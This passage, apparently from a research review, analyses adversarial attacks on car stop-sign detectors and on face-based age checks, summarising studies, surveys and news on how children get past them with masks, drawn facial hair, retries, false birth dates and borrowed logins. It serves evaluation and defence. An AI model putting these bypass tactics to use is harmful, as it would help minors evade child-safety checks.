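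Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the car that the stickers fooled remembers signs, while the one car without this memory resisted all six stickers tried on it. The scoring may account for some of this, since an attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign, presumably even briefly, before passing it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, which seems about right. They could not determine why one car was so much easier to fool than the published transfer rates suggested. Its maker may have adjusted the detector to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model because new designs take years to reach production cars.

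### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Failing to detect a stop sign matters only if the car then drives through it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, tested whether this happens with a complete self-driving system. The researchers recorded how detectors responded to real attacked stop signs and fed these responses into a driving simulator, which handled the tracking, planning and braking. This reversed the usual arrangement by using a physical attack and simulating the rest of the system.

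The earlier attacks succeeded between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time when tested on the detectors alone. In the complete system, the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The car only has to detect the sign reliably at some point while it still has room to brake, so an attack can succeed in most frames without changing how the car drives. However, the same team then designed an attack for the complete system, and it did cause violations.

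### Cheap props and age checks

Simulated disguises got many faces past the age estimators that Sarridis and colleagues tested, but Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* points out that those were "isolated" models. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and Princeton tried real props, including masks and other party costumes, on vendors' own software. They tested three leading face-based systems that seemed likely to be used for Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Lavoipierre (2025) reported their preliminary findings for the Australian broadcaster ABC News in *VPNs, 'Old Man' Masks, and AI*. Shaanan Cohney, one of the researchers, said that every vendor had at least one easy bypass using items from a discount shop.

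Most of the tactics did not work reliably. Cohney said he and the students had succeeded "a bunch of times" in about 20 minutes of trying, and that a user who could keep retrying would probably get through. The article does not give the number of failed attempts, so there is no attack success rate to compare with the simulations.

It also doesn't give the participants' ages. If they were ordinary university students, most would have passed an age check for 16 without a disguise. A full mask that works for a student would probably also work for a 13-year-old because it hides the wearer's face, but a false moustache might not, since most of the face stays visible.

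The vendors' trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), replied that researchers sometimes use demonstration systems "which don't have all the security controls switched on". Its executive director, Iain Corby, said he would be surprised if a cheap mask fooled the most up-to-date models, and that the industry certification scheme's laboratory tests many kinds of mask. Cohney confirmed that his team had used the vendors' demonstration interfaces, but said the companies provide these to show that their technology has no vulnerabilities. Because it isn't known which defences were active, the result is good evidence that the demonstration systems are vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the systems customers would install are.

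Customers don't always install the full set of defences, though. Corby said that one client in Britain had asked for many security controls to be removed and that some platforms had allowed unlimited attempts. British authorities fined AVS Group over an age check that lacked liveness detection, according to Biometric Update. The AVPA is probably right that demonstrations can make a product look less secure than it is, but if a service's owner has switched the defences off, the service can be less secure than its certificate suggests.

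Corby also said that some providers might spot 97% of attacks and others 98%. Retries make an attacker much more likely to evade detection. If each attempt has a 3% chance of going undetected and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 goes undetected is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. With a 2% chance per attempt, it is 33%. The attacker's actual chance of success could be lower, because attempts with the same mask are not independent and an undetected mask must also look old enough.

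In March 2026, eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, reported that platforms had let children under 16 repeat the same check until it judged them to be 16 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules says eSafety*. Limiting attempts would not make the model more accurate, but a low success rate per attempt would then give much more protection.

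Cohney also co-wrote *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), which draws on five focus groups with 15 children and cites the ABC article as evidence that disguises are a likely way around the ban. It includes children's own accounts of getting past checks, but not the systematic measurements that the ABC article described as under way.

Some claims of success remain disputed. A 13-year-old Australian told the BBC that she had passed Snapchat's check with a photograph of her mother. One of Snapchat's age-check suppliers, k-ID, called this "extremely improbable" because its software detects still images. The BBC did not say whether it had confirmed the claim. Certification makes k-ID's answer plausible, but only the logs from that attempt could show whether the photograph worked.

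### What the Australian trial tested

Before its ban took effect, the Australian government funded a large trial of age-check technology. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British accreditation body, led the trial, and the software-testing company KJR ran the technical tests. Thirteen vendors of age estimation took part. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) concludes that the systems had "robust resilience to known presentation threats" and that fooling one with an altered image was hard but not impossible.

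Its chapter on spoofing mostly describes defences and certificates, and does not give the share of attacks that each product stopped. Two vendors had passed iBeta's Level 2 tests, another was still developing its liveness detection, and the basic version of one product had no protection against spoofing, so customers had to add their own. The entries for some other vendors record only a claim to follow the standard or the results of internal tests.

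The trial did test some attacks. One vendor's product, for instance, passed a liveness test that used fake images and pre-recorded selfies. But the chapter lists printed photographs, recorded videos and digitally altered faces as presentation attacks, and not a live person wearing a false beard, makeup or a mask. The trial's conclusion therefore provides little evidence about the disguises that Sarridis and colleagues simulated, and it does not contradict the Melbourne and Princeton findings.

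Cohney criticised the trial as an industry-run study, while the certification body describes itself as an independent third party. The trial's limited scope matters more than its independence for interpreting the results. Colm Gannon, who advised the trial, told Reuters that whenever advisers raised circumvention, they were told it was not part of the trial (Kaye, 2026). Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* also describes the trial as a study of whether private age checks were feasible and whether vendors' claims were true. KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, treats accuracy and resistance to circumvention as separate criteria in its *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026). This is sensible, because a product can estimate cooperative users' ages well and still be easy to fool.

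### Accounts that nobody checked

After the ban began in December 2025, KJR tested the platforms themselves. Its testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms, giving the user's age as 16, the youngest allowed. The nine platforms would have rejected anyone who admitted to being under 16, but none of them ever asked for proof of age. The tenth, the live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without proof.

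No platform in these tests asked for a face, so it did not matter which camera defences were switched on. The platforms relied on what they call age inference, which means guessing a user's age from account activity and asking for stronger evidence only if the guess raises doubts. They have plenty of data for this, including what a user watches, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

A simple formula shows what this does to the value of a good classifier. Let c be the chance that a platform asks an underage user for a face scan, and s the chance that the user then passes it. If nothing else blocks the account, the share who keep access is

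1 − c(1 − s).

If c is 10%, an improved classifier that cuts s from 60% to 20% reduces access only from 96% to 92%. If c is zero, the classifier makes no difference. An age-check study that measures only s, whether in simulation or with real disguises, can't predict how many children will get through.

KJR's test doesn't show that c is zero for children. Meta objected that the accounts had declared a permitted age and that it was unclear whether they had behaved as a real under-16-year-old's would. That is a fair objection, because a platform that correctly recognised an adult tester would have had no reason to ask for proof of age. But some accounts received advertisements for youth banking products, which KJR's director took as a sign that the platforms had registered the user's age range.

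The AVPA replied that "age assurance has barely been tried", according to Biometric Update. That is correct for these 50 accounts, so the test is evidence about the platforms' decision rules, not about any vendor's classifier.

### Replayed photographs

In *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, Korshunov, George and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland tested research models, not products, but their results are relevant to whether vendors can reuse defences from face recognition. The researchers displayed 3,504 face photographs on a tablet, recorded the screen with three phones, and gave the recordings to several age models with no liveness or attack detection.

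The models sorted the replayed faces into seven age groups almost as well as the originals. Their accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most about 0.06 and rose in a few cases. This is expected, because an age model estimates the age of the face in an image and isn't trained to reject faces shown on a screen.

In the more informative test, the team added two presentation attack detectors developed for face recognition. On the kind of data used to train them, their average error rates were 2.1% and 7.5%, with thresholds set to balance the two types of error. On the new images, the averages ranged from 39% to 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

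The researchers conclude that age checks need their own attack detectors. Attacks on an age check differ from attacks on face recognition because any older face will do, and the detectors' training data contained hardly any children. But the "genuine" images in this test were photographs collected from the internet, whereas a real age check would record a live face with a phone. The average error combines accepted attacks with rejected genuine images, and the paper does not separate the two. Some of the failure may therefore come from unfamiliar genuine photographs and might disappear in a real product. The study shows that a detector's laboratory score may not hold under new conditions, but it does not measure how well certified products stop replays.

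### Why cars and age checks seem to disagree

Carefully designed stickers mostly failed on cars, while cheap props got past every age check in the Melbourne and Princeton study. These results are not directly comparable because the two studies counted success differently. Wang and colleagues averaged over all 30 combinations. In Cohney's statement, a vendor counted as beaten if at least one tactic worked. By that rule, one of the four cars and all three age checks were beaten. Even if cars and age checks were equally likely to be beaten, a split at least this lopsided against the age checks would occur about one time in nine.

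The attackers' tasks also differed. An attacker hiding a road sign must succeed throughout the car's approach, while a user with unlimited retries on an age check needs to succeed only once, as does an attacker who wants a car to see a false sign. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars. Their formula suggests that false signs would have been much more effective than the hiding attacks, so testing them might have made the cars look far less secure.

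Designed patterns and props probably work for different reasons too. The stickers exploited details of one detector and then had to work on another whose design was unknown. A mask of an old man shows wrinkles, which any age-estimation model has to learn, so it doesn't depend on one model's details. This would explain why props work on several vendors' systems, but nobody has tested this explanation by trying both on the same product.

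Tests of products include the real camera, software and decision rules, which no simulation fully reproduces. But they cover few versions, and their results go out of date quickly. After British users got past age checks with animated characters, the AVPA said the industry had fixed the problem as soon as it noticed, though Corby acknowledged that some providers might not have caught up. Cohney's early results suggested such characters still worked some of the time. Car makers can also change their software after a disclosure. Outsiders cannot check whether the vulnerable car has improved, because Wang and colleagues agreed not to reveal which cars they had tested.

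Outside testers can rarely tell which part of a product stopped an attack. When a mask fails, the liveness check may have detected it, or the model may have estimated a low age. A vendor could resolve much of this uncertainty by letting testers try the same props with its defences on and off, and by publishing the outcome of every attempt along with the software version.

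## Which attacks people attempt: surveys, incident reports and threat models

The number of children who get past an age check depends partly on the attack distribution, the mix of tricks that children try, so a simulator could reproduce every false beard perfectly and still mislead a tester about that number. When British researchers asked children how they had got past checks, many more mentioned a false birth date than a disguise, and a false birth date works without any classifier error.

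### The worst case and the expected rate

Security testers often ask whether any allowed attack can succeed. A regulator who wants to know how many children get through needs an average over real attempts instead. If A is the set of attacks that a test allows, s(a) the success rate of attack a, and w(a) the share of real attempts that use it, the two quantities are

worst case = max s(a), over every a in A

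expected rate = Σ w(a) s(a).

Suppose three disguises succeed 60%, 20% and 5% of the time and make up 5%, 15% and 80% of real attempts. The worst-case success rate is 60% and the expected rate is 10%. A tester who weights the three disguises equally gets 28%, which is neither the worst case nor the expected rate.

The worst case can be even higher when a child has unlimited retries and can try every disguise. If a tester tests 15 disguises separately on every face and each one succeeds on 20% of faces, between 20% (if the same faces succeed every time) and 100% of people could get through with at least one.

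The expected rate can't exceed the worst case as long as people use only attacks from A. But if A contains only disguises and most children borrow an older brother's account, the real bypass rate may well be higher than the "worst case" in the test report.

### What Internet Matters counted

In May 2026 the British online safety organisation Internet Matters published *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report named after the law that requires many services in Britain to check users' ages. Internet Matters surveyed children aged 9 to 16 and their parents online between 15 September and 1 October 2025. Of the children, 32% said they had got past an age check in the previous two months. Age checks were easy to get past according to 46% of the children and difficult according to 17%, and the rest said neither or didn't know.

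Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children, the figure given by Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026). Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks* gives 1,000, probably because the report's methodology page describes the yearly programme as a survey of 1,000 children before giving the size of this survey. The mistake hardly affects the precision of the 32% figure, whose 95% margin of error for a random sample would be 2.6 percentage points with 1,270 children and 2.9 with 1,000.

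DPA's *Children can evade online age checks with fake moustache, study shows* (2026) contains a more serious error, because it reports a share of the children, 46%, as about half of the controls. Internet Matters collected the children's opinions and didn't test any controls. Only 53% of the children reported being asked to verify their age in those two months. Internet Matters also counted typing in a birth date as an age check, so a child who answered "easy" may have been thinking only of that.

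The 32% figure also has limits. Parents answered first and then handed the survey to their children, so some children may have hidden what they had done and others may have exaggerated it. The survey began only about seven weeks after the new duties to protect children came into force. By July 2026, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, services were introducing age checks on an unprecedented scale, so the mix of checks that children meet has probably changed since the survey.

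### The drawn moustache

The story that made headlines comes from a different part of the research, seven online focus groups that Internet Matters held in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents. The mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught him drawing a moustache on his face, and that the age check had then put his age at 15. Participants described several cases in which drawn facial hair worked, but nobody counted the attempts or failures.

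Internet Matters' own summary for parents, *Are children safer online?* (2026), gives the 32% and then lists false birthdays and drawn facial hair together as examples of the methods used, which makes the moustache look like a survey result. The Age Verification Providers Association, the vendors' trade body, asked about this. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* says Internet Matters confirmed that the facial hair came only from the focus groups.

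The anecdote also lacks a control. A 12-year-old boy in the focus groups said that Roblox, a gaming platform, had also estimated his age as 15, apparently without any disguise. The moustache may have added three years to the other boy's estimate or none at all. Drawn moustaches were the weakest of the disguises that Sarridis and colleagues simulated, which makes it more plausible that the moustache had no effect. An estimate of 15 would also fail a check with a threshold of 16 or 18.

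If accurate, the mother's account shows that a child thought of the trick, tried it and got through. That matters for a worst-case test, where one success counts, but it is almost no evidence of the expected rate.

The Age Verification Providers Association argues that credible liveness detection should stop someone from passing with a drawn moustache or a cartoon character. The association is right about the cartoon, but a liveness check alone gives no grounds for rejecting a live boy with a drawn moustache.

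### Routes that a disguise simulator leaves out

A larger survey, BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), did count disguises. The British government commissioned it, and it covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. It found that 39% had got past an age check at some time and another 14% had tried and failed. The most common approach was posing as someone else, which 24% of all the children had done. Of that 24%, 45% mentioned a false birth date, 11% a parent's or relative's identification, 5% another person's identification, and 6% altered images or disguises.

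The table gives both surveys' results as percentages of all children. The figures marked "about" are BMG's percentages multiplied by 24%. BMG seems to have collected these details in an open question that many children left blank, so the conversion assumes that those who didn't answer used the same methods as those who did.

| Route | Internet Matters, past two months | BMG Research, ever | Would a simulated disguise test it? |
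|---|---|---|---|
| False birth date | 13% | about 11% | No |
| Someone else's login | 9% | – | No |
| Someone else's device | 8% | – | No |
| VPN or other change of apparent location | 7% | 10% | No |
| Someone else's identification | 6% | about 4% | No |
| Random photo shown to a face check | 3% | – | No |
| Altered image or disguise | – | about 1% | Partly |

(A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user appear to be in another country, where the service may not ask for proof of age.)

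The order of the routes differs between surveys. Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, also found that 32% had got around age checks, but VPNs were the most common route there, at 12%. The surveys differ in age groups, dates and questions, so the matching 32% is a coincidence and the different order may not mean that children changed their habits.

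The trade body objects that a false birth date shows an absence of age-check technology rather than a failure of it, and that borrowed logins and devices are a form of collusion. That is a fair defence of a vendor's classifier, but it doesn't help a platform that wants to know how many children are on it, because a child who enters a false birth year still gets in.

Disguises may be rare partly because few children have encountered a check that estimates age from a face. Only 26% of the children in BMG Research's survey had ever done so, while 57% had encountered a tick box. If everyone who used an altered image or a disguise did so on a face check, they make up about one in 18 of the children who had encountered one. Disguises could therefore become much more common as services add face checks, even if the children who encounter these checks are no more likely to use a disguise than they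 are now.

BMG also reports methods only for children who had got past a check, which leaves out the 14% who tried and failed. If disguises usually fail, they would be rare on this list even if many children try them. The survey doesn't give a success rate per attempt either. It found that 74% of the children who had ever tried had succeeded at least once (39 out of 53), but a child who failed nine times and then got through counts as a success.

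Many children avoid the check instead of attacking it. In the same survey, 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age checks or because its checks were easy to get around. In September 2026, children had no reason to disguise their faces when creating an account on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat or Instagram, because sign-up still depended solely on the age the user declared, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026).

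Parents help as well. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents had actively helped their child past a check and another 9% had allowed it. One 12-year-old girl said her mother had supplied her own ID so that the girl could livestream on TikTok. The document was genuine, so even a perfect document checker would have accepted it.

### Rules that fit a real attacker

Long before face checks became common, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and may change, who moves first, and whether the game repeats.

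Real attackers face very different limits on what they can change. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop or re-film it as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A person on a banned list walking past guards can wear any disguise that doesn't look suspicious, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example.

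Under these rules, an unattended age check is close to the stolen-phone case. No guard watches the camera, so the child doesn't have to look natural or even start from their own face. A simulator that adds neat beards to children's own photographs covers only a small part of the attacks the rules allow.

Their best-known example is a stop sign. Designing a subtle sticker that fools a car takes effort and expertise, and the sticker may not work on the car in question. Knocking the sign over takes neither and works from every angle and in any light, and the wind already does it without an attacker. In their view, the existence of an easier attack that needs no labelling error suggests that the game may miss something important about the system's security. The same argument applies to entering a false birth date to get past an age check.

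But people don't always choose the easiest attack. Human drivers notice a missing sign, and someone will probably put it back, whereas a sticker could stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, but they object to requiring that attacks be hard to notice.

Pierazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, judge an attack's realism by the object the attacker has to produce. An attacker can often calculate which input numbers would fool a model. But the attacker has to change a real thing, such as a piece of malware, and perhaps no working version of it yields those numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask which changes the attacker can make, whether the object still does its job, whether it looks plausible and whether the change survives the system's preprocessing.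 An image editor that reshapes the jaw while adding a beard fails on the first point, because it makes a change that an attacker couldn't make with a false beard.

These two criticisms describe errors that bias a simulated result in opposite directions. Ignoring real-world constraints makes each attack look too strong, while testing only a short list of attacks makes the whole system look too safe. The errors could cancel out only by luck in a particular study.

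### Attackers who don't compute gradients

A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, and many published attacks use gradients to find the most damaging change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against the published attacks.

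They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone has to notice an attack before they can report it, and a successful one may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues' second source, a security company's data from a working detector of phishing websites, is more informative. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. However, they looked only at pages that made the detector unsure. A sophisticated attack would make the detector accept a page with high confidence,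 so the page would never reach the sample. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also argue that researchers poorly measure the resources an attack takes. Papers usually count how many times the attacker queries the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort. Age-check studies could easily record effort, for instance by timing volunteers as they put on a disguise.

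*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the six most studied kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 industrial practitioners. All six applied to AI systems in use, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that real ones would seldom have. Someone in a disguise, such as a child wearing a false beard, doesn't need that information, so this criticism applies much more to computed patterns than to simulated disguises.

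Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks, since robust models are costly and less accurate and other design choices could avoid the risk. Age checks are probably not among those applications, because so many of their users want them to fail. But the point about design still applies, since replacing a birth-date box or limiting retries may stop more children than a more robust age model would.

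### Why past behaviour is not a ceiling

The main reply to this is that attackers change their methods when the defence changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It reports using new techniques to circumvent seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Testing those defences only against older attacks had made them look much stronger than they were. The attackers were experts, though, so the result shows what skilled opponents can do rather than what most people will do.

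In terms of the expected rate, both the success rates and the weights depend on the defence d:

expected rate under d = Σ w(a | d) s(a | d).

If a survey was taken while most platforms relied on birth dates, its estimate of w applies to that defence. When a platform then requires a face scan, the weight on false birth dates must fall, but nobody knows how much of it will move to disguises, borrowed identification or other platforms.

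Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters, because a defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and train a model to recognise them, while attackers who move second can study the defence and choose their method accordingly. Companies that run age checks alternate between moving first and moving second, and their users learn quickly whether a trick has worked. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a Facebook spam system that combines several layers and doesn't respond instantly, which should make it harder for attackers to learn from their failures.

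The surveys contain some signs that children adapt their methods. Internet Matters found that these varied with what children were trying to reach, and suggests that stricter checks push them towards VPNs and other people's identification, though its data can't rule out other explanations. Children also learn tricks from others, so a method invented by one child can spread to many. Among children in the BMG survey who had got past a check, at least half had learned how from friends their own age (the report gives both 50% and 59%), and 18% had learned from online videos.

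In the same survey, however, 44% of children who had got past a check said that harder or more accurate checks would make them less likely to do it again, and only 12% said that nothing would deter them. These are predictions about their own behaviour, so they deserve some scepticism, but they suggest that a tester would be wrong to assume that every child who fails with one method tries another.

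### From a simulated rate to a number of children

An attack's success rate in simulation can be a poor estimate of how many children get through. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 minors want to use a service whose face check would refuse all of them if they wore no disguise.

| Step | Share of the previous group | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Want to use the service | – | 1,000 |
| Try a disguise | 10% | 100 |
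| Apply it as the simulator shows it | 60% | 60 |
| The model wrongly judges them old enough | 36% | 21.6 |
| Other checks let them through | 80% | 17.3 |

About 17 children get through. Applying the simulated rate of 36% to all 1,000 would predict 360, about 21 times as many. The 36% is close to the flip rate that Sarridis and colleagues found for generated beards, and the other numbers are made up.

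The result depends on several assumptions, including that a badly applied disguise never works and that each child tries only once. If a badly applied disguise works half as often as a good one, about six more children get through, for a total of 23. With three independent attempts each, about 38 of the 60 children who apply the disguise well would get through, instead of 17. Real retries are not independent, so they would add fewer.

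The calculation also assumes that the children who try a disguise are typical of the 1,000. If they are mostly older children, whose estimated ages are already near the threshold, the model might err on half of them, and 24 would get through. Finally, the calculation assumes that the 80% holds for children who have fooled the model. This assumption would fail if a false beard raised a child's estimated age above the threshold but also set off a separate detector.

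The simulator estimates only one of the four percentages, the flip rate. Because all four are multiplied together, a twofold error in the share who try a disguise matters as much as a twofold error in the flip rate, and survey estimates of that share are much less certain.

If another 80 of the 1,000 children use an adult's login or identification, a route the simulator never covered, and 90% of them succeed, the total rises by 72 to 89. Disguises account for only a fifth of that total. If the vendor halves the model's error rate on disguised faces from 36% to 18%, the total falls only to 81.

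The improvement shrinks further if children who fail with a disguise try another method. Suppose that half of them borrow an adult's login and succeed at the same 90% rate. The vendor's improvement then lowers the total only from 127 to 122, because nearly half of the children whom the better model stops get in with a borrowed login. Halving the success rate of borrowed logins and identification instead, perhaps through the fresh checks on existing accounts that the trade body recommends, would cut the total from 127 to 72.

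## Defences trained on simulated attacks

A vendor that wants its age check to resist false beards will probably train it on simulated ones, because photographs of children in real disguises are scarce. Training a defence this way gives testers a second way to check the simulation. If a defence trained only on simulated disguises stops real ones, the simulation may have captured something that real disguises share. But the defence might have worked just as well without the simulated images, so the experiment needs a control.

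### Synthetic makeup and real impostors

Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, built a detector for people who use makeup to pass for someone else. Many honest users also wear makeup, so the detector can't reject everyone who wears it. It compares the new photograph with the stored photograph of the person the user claims to be. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into 512 numbers, and a classifier uses the differences between the two sets to detect attacks.

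The team found no public collection with enough real makeup attacks for training, so it made 3,290 synthetic ones. Software warped one person's face towards the shape of another's, and a generative model then copied the second person's makeup onto it. The genuine examples were pairs of unaltered photographs of the same person.

The researchers tested the detector on 428 comparisons involving real makeup, taken from online tutorials in which people made themselves up to look like someone else. The equal error rate was 0.7% with one face-recognition network and 3.3% with another. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of genuine attempts it rejects.

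The simulated makeup may have contributed little to this apparent success of synthetic training. Every attack in the training set paired photographs of two different people, while every genuine example paired two photographs of the same person. The classifier could have learned mainly to tell whether two photographs show the same person, which face recognition already does.

Results for a commercial face recogniser in the same paper suggest that this is a real possibility. At one threshold, the recogniser accepted 2.1% of the makeup attacks and rejected 0.08% of genuine attempts. At a stricter threshold, it accepted none of the attacks and rejected 6.3% of genuine attempts. Its equal error rate must be 2.1% or less, which is in the same range as the detector's, although the team had not trained it on the synthetic attacks. The comparison is rough because some of the genuine photographs came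 from different collections. The paper does not include a control classifier trained on pairs of different people without warping or added makeup, which would show whether the simulation improved the detector.

The same synthetic images also produced some poor detectors. One that compared skin texture had an equal error rate of 34%, and one that used only the new photograph had 39%, compared with 50% for guessing. Good results on real makeup therefore depended heavily on what the detector measured. Rathgeb and colleagues note that a detector may learn the artefacts of one makeup-transfer program. They suggest using several programs, although this didn't improve the results in their experiments.

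### Simplified attacks on malware detectors

An older malware study, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), has the controls that the makeup study lacks. The researchers trained one version of each malicious-PDF detector on a real attack, which altered actual files and checked that the files still did harm. They trained another version on a simplified attack, which altered only the numbers that the detector extracts from a file. Then they ran the real attack against every version, starting from 100 malicious files. The table gives the share of files for which the attack failed.

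| Detector | No defence | Trained on simplified attacks | Trained on simplified attacks with added limits | Trained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |

These figures show how much of the possible improvement came from simplified attacks. If r is the share of attacks that a detector resists, that fraction is

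G = (r(simplified) − r(none)) / (r(real) − r(none)).

G is 58% for SL2013, 71% for Hidost and slightly over 100% for PDFRate. The real attack was the same in all three cases, so whether a simulation is good enough for training depends on the classifier as well as the attack. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by its structure, while PDFRate uses its content and metadata such as its size.

Tong and colleagues made the simplified attack more realistic by stopping it from changing features that can't change without breaking the malicious file, including eight of the about 6,000 features in SL2013. With these limits, G rose to 89% for SL2013 and just over 100% for Hidost. The equivalent for an age check would be to stop an image editor from changing the eyes or jaw when it adds a beard.

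Training on one real attack did not reliably protect against another. The version of PDFRate trained on the first real attack resisted only 30% of attempts with a different real attack, while the version trained on simplified attacks resisted all of them. An age check trained only on photographs of one kind of costume beard might likewise be fooled by other kinds.

### Why an inaccurate simulation can still be good training

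To train a model against attacks, developers usually look for the most damaging attack in an allowed set S and adjust the model to reduce its loss, a measure of its error, on that attack. Suppose that S includes every attack in R, the set of attacks that people can really carry out. Then, for any model,

maximum loss over R ≤ maximum loss over S.

Reducing the maximum loss over S therefore also limits the loss from real attacks, even if S contains many attacks that nobody could carry out. In an invented example, the simulated attacks succeed 80% of the time and the real ones 20%. If training cuts the simulated rate to 5% and S covers the real attacks, the real rate should also be low. The simulation was useful for training although it overstated the original danger by a factor of four. (This is only approximate in practice, because developers can't search all of S.)

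Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) provide an early example with images in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. The usual training at the time simulated an attacker who could change every pixel slightly. Under strong attacks, models trained this way correctly classified fewer than 40% of faces with patterned eyeglass frames and fewer than half of stop signs with stickers. For the models that did best against the glasses, accuracy on unaltered faces fell from 99% to below 70%.

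The team then trained models on images partly covered by a patterned rectangle. The rectangle doesn't look much like a pair of glasses, but both cover part of the image with a strong pattern. The new models did much better against the glasses, and the best version correctly classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers.

All these tests were digital. Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on protection against physical attacks, since a real sticker also has to work from several viewpoints. That is plausible for a clear photograph, but a camera can weaken the classifier as well as the attack, as it did in the corridor experiment on makeup.

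A later study found that training on unrealistic attacks gives full protection in some fields and almost none in others. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this training on detectors of botnet traffic (network traffic from hijacked computers), text classifiers and malware detectors. The botnet detectors resisted every realistic attack in all three datasets. The text classifiers gained between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on realistic attacks gave, and generating up to four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help. The malware detectors gained little or nothing.

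The researchers explain that unrealistic attacks are useful if they shift a model's inputs in the same direction as realistic attacks and about as far. Their results fit this only partly. On one botnet dataset, the similarity in direction was 0.88 (1 means identical), and training on unrealistic attacks still gave complete protection, although the realistic attacks shifted the inputs about four times as far. On a dataset of film reviews, the similarity was 0.89 and the distances were nearly equal, but training on unrealistic attacks gave only 31% of the possible improvement against one realistic attack.

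Coverage may explain the text results better. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the realistic text attacks were spread over a wider range of inputs than the unrealistic ones. In terms of the inequality, R was not contained in S, so low loss over S did not guarantee low loss over the rest of R. For disguises, this suggests that developers should vary the shape, colour and neatness of a simulated beard before generating more copies of the same one.

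### Age checks trained on drawn disguises

Sarridis and colleagues tried to protect the age estimators that their drawn disguises had fooled. They kept each model's image-processing layers fixed and trained a small new classifier on top, using photographs that included some children with drawn disguises. For each version, they reported the share of children correctly refused under whichever of the four disguises worked best.

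MiVOLO was the weakest model. When disguised images made up 1% of the children's photographs, ordinary training gave it a worst-disguise score of 59.2%. BPA, a method that groups similar training images and changes how much weight each group gets, raised the score to 93.0% with the same proportion of disguised images. With ordinary training, the score rose to 73.9% when the proportion of disguised images was increased to 5%, and to 81.4% when it was increased to 10%.

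These scores do not show how many adults the new classifiers would refuse, because the test set contained only children. A classifier that refused everyone would score 100%. The service would need to know how the change affected adults, especially those with real beards.

The experiment also can't show protection against real cosmetics, because the same software drew the disguises for training and testing. Only the children's training photographs had drawn disguises, so a classifier could learn that a drawn beard means a child without getting any better at judging the face. This might stop a child who draws a beard with a marker, if it looks enough like the software's version. A costume beard could still fool the classifier, since it may look more like the real beards on adults in the training set. The team had already made more realistic disguises with a generative model, so testing the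 new classifiers on those would have been an easy first check.

In *DiffClean*, Gavas, Hegde and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to remove makeup from a photograph before passing it to an unchanged age estimator. They trained the model on 600 images, and in half of these, software had copied makeup from five reference photographs onto other people's faces.

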